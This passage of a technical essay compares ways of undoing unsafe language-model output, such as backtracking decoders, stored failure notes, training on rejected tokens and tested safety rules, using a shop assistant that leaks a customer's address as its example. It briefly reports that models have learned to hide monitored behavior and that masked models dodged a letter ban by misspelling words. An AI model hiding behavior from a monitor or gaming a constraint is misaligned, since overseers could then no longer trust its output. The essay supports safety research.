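Masking goes back one token after an error, while rejection sampling goes back to the start. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) describes a method, AprAD, that uses the record to choose a point in between. AprAD adds the failed text to the record and calculates how this changes the probability of each token in that text. Starting from the beginning, it keeps each token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. It draws a replacement for the first token it rejects and continues from there.

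In the two-letter example, recording *aa* lowers the probability of a first *a* from 0.70 to 0.50. AprAD therefore keeps that letter 71% of the time and otherwise replaces it with *b*. The final probabilities of *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.14, between those of masking and correct reweighting.

Melcer and colleagues tested this on 25 short writing tasks, each of which banned one vowel. Human raters scored the quality of each text from 1 to 5. They also scored how well it followed the intent of the ban from 1 to 3, with an automatic 1 if the vowel appeared:

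| Method | Quality | Intent | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| Restart with a record of failures | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

With masking, the model often got round the ban by misspelling words. When the letter "i" was banned, its instructions for tying a tie mentioned a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". Restarting did badly mainly because it often used up the limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words. AprAD went back far enough for the model to choose different words, but it used about four times as much computation as ordinary generation.

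For the shop's response, though, recording the exact text would rarely lead AprAD back to the promise. Suppose that the four address tokens, in that exact wording, have a 60% chance of following token 31. Three quarters of the remaining 40% is safe, so if AprAD retried from there, recording the four tokens would raise the chance of a safe retry from 30% to 75%. But the record covers only one path from the promise to the address. If each of the 13 tokens in between had a probability of 50%, AprAD would return to the promise or earlier less than once in 10,000 times.

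For the same reason, the record does not block a paraphrase. The recorded text includes the greeting, so the record no longer applies if the model writes "Hi" instead of "Hello", even if it then gives the address in the same words. If a response has ten places where either of two words would do, it has 1,024 versions, and the software would have to record each one separately.

Recording the neighbors of a failure, as CARS does, helps little here. A grammar can rule out thousands of tokens at a position, but the shop's assistant could still finish safely after almost any token. Parys and colleagues say their method is weakest when violations appear late and share no early prefix that the software can rule out.

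### Banned patterns

A pattern can match a phrase wherever it occurs, whatever comes before it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, use patterns to remove clichés from generated fiction. In stories by one model, for example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Their sampler waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared and then returns to the phrase's first token. It multiplies that token's probability by

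$$10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1, and draws again. The penalty applies only at that position. Banning the first token everywhere would do much more damage: if the tokens of "catatonic" are "cat" and "atonic", it would also ban every other word that starts with the token "cat".

At full strength, the sampler removed all occurrences of 8,000 patterns, and a judge model rated the writing slightly higher than before. Banning the patterns' first tokens everywhere reduced the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100. Backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. A safety list should slow the model much less, because disclosures are rarer than clichés.

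At lower strengths, the sampler allows a banned phrase if the model has no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and the word "tapestry" has a probability of 99%. With $s = 0.2$, the penalty reduces this to about 1%, but the next candidate has only 0.05%, so "tapestry" is still the most likely choice. This is sensible for style rules but dangerous for safety rules. If the response has firmly promised to give the address, the address becomes very probable and a weak ban would allow it, so a safety rule needs full strength.

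In the shop's response, the sampler would return to token 31 and block the house number at token 32. With the values assumed earlier, the other tokens at that position lead to a safe ending 88% of the time, almost as often as the 90% for returning to before the promise, and the software erases four tokens instead of 26. A short return can therefore work well if the software also blocks the token that began the violation. In the remaining 12% of cases, the disclosure starts differently, such as with the street name, and the pattern is most likely to miss these disclosures.

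### Notes about past failures

A note in ordinary language can describe a failure in general terms and so cover paraphrases too. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind, in which an agent writes a reflection on its failed attempts and reads it before later ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) included Reflexion in a comparison on simulated household tasks, where it raised the success rate from 29% to 47% with Llama 4 Scout and from 73% to 98% with a Gemma 4 model.

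*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that, on two sets of tasks, agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. But for a method that stored only the lessons, without the evidence behind them, memory made performance worse most often when the lessons came from failed runs alone, about 9% of the time.

Writing down a lesson doesn't guarantee that the failure won't recur. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a run of 500 tasks with 142 confirmed failures, 81% of which closely resembled at least one later failure. The paper matched failures by the similarity of their written diagnoses, so some of these pairs may have had different causes.

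The timing of a note matters too. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps lessons outside the agent's context until it detects a failure, then shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It stores a new lesson only after checking that the agent has recovered. On new online shopping tasks, a fixed collection of lessons raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.364. When the agent also had the whole collection in its context throughout, the reward fell to 0.296. In another system, which always kept its lessons in the context, deleting those about failures raised the reward from 0.335 to 0.391. One agent with such lessons in its context found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

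Leaving the failed attempt in the context can also do harm. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused an agent partway through household tasks and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into its history, without changing anything in the simulated house. The success rate fell by 4 to 9 percentage points, 1.9 to 3.8 points more than after neutral text of the same length. This is a reason to be cautious about models that keep the retracted text in their context after a reset.

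### Naming what the model must not write

A note that names the forbidden content may prompt the model to produce it. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) described this problem in chatbots: telling a model not to mention a topic can make it more likely to mention it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model wrote a word that its instructions had banned:

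| Effect of the instruction on the banned word | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised its probability | 27% |
| Left it about the same or lowered it slightly | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than ten percentage points, but not enough | 40% |

Naming the word therefore backfired in a minority of the failures, and in the largest group the instruction worked but was too weak. The paper suggests banning a category, such as any city, instead of a single word, such as Paris. It is unclear how far such findings apply to safety policies. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which also studied this effect, measured the probabilities of single words instead of complete responses, and it acknowledges that real policies are more complicated than banning one word.

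The self-criticism in CARE avoided most of these problems because it appeared only after a flag and used general terms, but it was too vague to stop the model from repeating its ideas. For the shop, a specific note would be worse, because quoting the address puts it back into the context, where the model can copy it. A better note would be an instruction to leave contact details out of any summary of the account.

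### Training on failures

Notes take up space in every context that includes them, while training changes the model itself. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced a direct penalty on unwanted tokens. If the model gives such a token probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-\log(1-p)$$

Training to reduce this penalty lowers $p$, but it is difficult to decide which tokens to penalize. If the developers penalized every token in the shop's failed response, the penalty would be 0.69 for a token with 50% probability and 4.6 for one with 99%. The largest penalties would therefore fall on near-certain tokens, which can hardly change the chance of a safe ending. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that penalizing commas and other trivial tokens in this way can destabilize training and damage the model's reasoning.

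RLBF's penalty for leaving a violation in place avoids that formula, but it doesn't single out the promise either. Methods that compare good and bad responses can also have side effects. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that direct preference optimization can make the preferred response less likely as well, which can weaken a model's safety training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds a similar effect in a common form of reinforcement learning, where penalties on wrong responses can leave correct ones less likely or barely more likely than before.

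Training at a precise rollback point can reduce the damage. Whenever the Antislop sampler backtracks, Paech and colleagues save the text before the banned phrase, the phrase's first token and several good alternatives. Their training method, FTPO, raises the alternatives above the rejected token, stops pushing once they are far enough ahead, and holds all other tokens close to their original scores. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on Gemma 3 12B, using 8,000 patterns:

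| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The method was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed 66% of a list of 1,000 patterns. It also depends on identifying the token that led to the failure. For a cliché, that is the first token of the phrase. If the method were applied to the shop's house number, the model would learn to avoid starting an address at that point but would be as likely as before to make the promise.

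Training against a checker is also risky because, in experiments, models penalized for behavior that a monitor detected have sometimes learned to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

### What a reliable safety record would need

*CORE* (2026) applies conflict-directed backjumping and clause learning to language-model reasoning, but its guarantees depend on the verifier being sound. Safety classifiers can't meet that condition because they raise false alarms.

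A safety record may not need to be perfectly sound, however. If the shop's assistant makes the promise in 10% of responses from token 9, then 6.5% of all responses make the promise and disclose the address, and 3.5% make it and comply. Banning the promise would exclude both groups and raise the chance of a safe response from 90% to 96%. A solver can't use such a ban, because the excluded part might contain the only solution. The shop needs only one good reply, and most good replies don't contain the promise.

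The loss still matters if the software collects many such rules. If 100 rules each wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless replies, independently of the others, together they would block almost 10%. The software should therefore keep a rule only if it identifies the smallest cause of the failure and passes a test on new cases.

Finding the smallest cause means removing possible causes one at a time and measuring how often the failure still occurs. The shop's case has three candidates: the address is in the context, the customer's identity is unconfirmed, and the assistant has promised to list everything. In the numbers above, the promise raises the disclosure rate from about 4% to 65%, so it belongs in the rule. If the model discloses the address just as often to confirmed customers, the lack of confirmation didn't affect its behavior, but that condition still belongs in the rule if the shop allows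 confirmed customers to see their own address. Testing three conditions with 100 continuations of 26 tokens each takes about 8,000 tokens, which is too slow for a live reply but practical for a one-off analysis.

The rule also needs a safe alternative. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from the mistakes of coding agents, has each rule specify when it applies, what the agent should avoid and what it should do instead. In that form, the shop's rule could be:

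- **When:** the context contains an address, and an unconfirmed customer asks for everything on file.
- **Avoid:** promising to list all the details.
- **Instead:** name the details that the assistant can share.

A checker that enforced this rule could flag the promise at token 18, so the software would erase nine tokens instead of 26. The software would still need to check for addresses, because about 4% of responses without the promise disclose one.

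Before the rule takes effect, the shop should test it on conversations that were not used to create it. These should include other customers, other ways of revealing an address, and harmless requests that the rule might block by mistake. If the rule blocks none of about 300 harmless conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of them in general. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a system that similarly holds back each new rule until it has passed a check.

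Testing only on the original failures can be misleading. *AIR* (2026) ran three kinds of agent on the same tasks for three rounds and wrote rules after each incident. The number of rules settled at 9, 11 and 6 for the three kinds of agent, and incidents became much rarer. This is good evidence that rules can stop repeats, but it gives little evidence of how well they work on new tasks.

A rule can also be right in general but wrong in particular cases. *LiSA* (2026) describes a system that turns reported safety failures into general policies and local exceptions. AgentGuard merges two rules only if they apply under equivalent conditions and require the same response. It keeps the exceptions when a broader rule replaces a narrower one. The shop might need an exception for a confirmed customer who wants to check a delivery address.

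Finally, the rule needs an expiry date or a condition for deleting it. A solver deletes learned clauses to save time, but they remain true as long as the formula stays the same. A safety rule can become wrong when the shop changes its policy, or unnecessary when the developers update the model. An unnecessary rule is hard to notice, because blocking the promise also hides whether the model would still go on to disclose the address.

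Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou explain that an agent's stored transcripts still contain actions it took because of the rule, and the agent can derive the same mistake from them again. Their system keeps transcripts and results but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. On science tasks with Llama 4 Scout, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for a system that stored its conclusions. The shop could follow this example by keeping the original failed conversation with the rule. After each model update, it could replay that conversation and others like it with the rule switched off, and delete the rule if the promise no longer led to the address.
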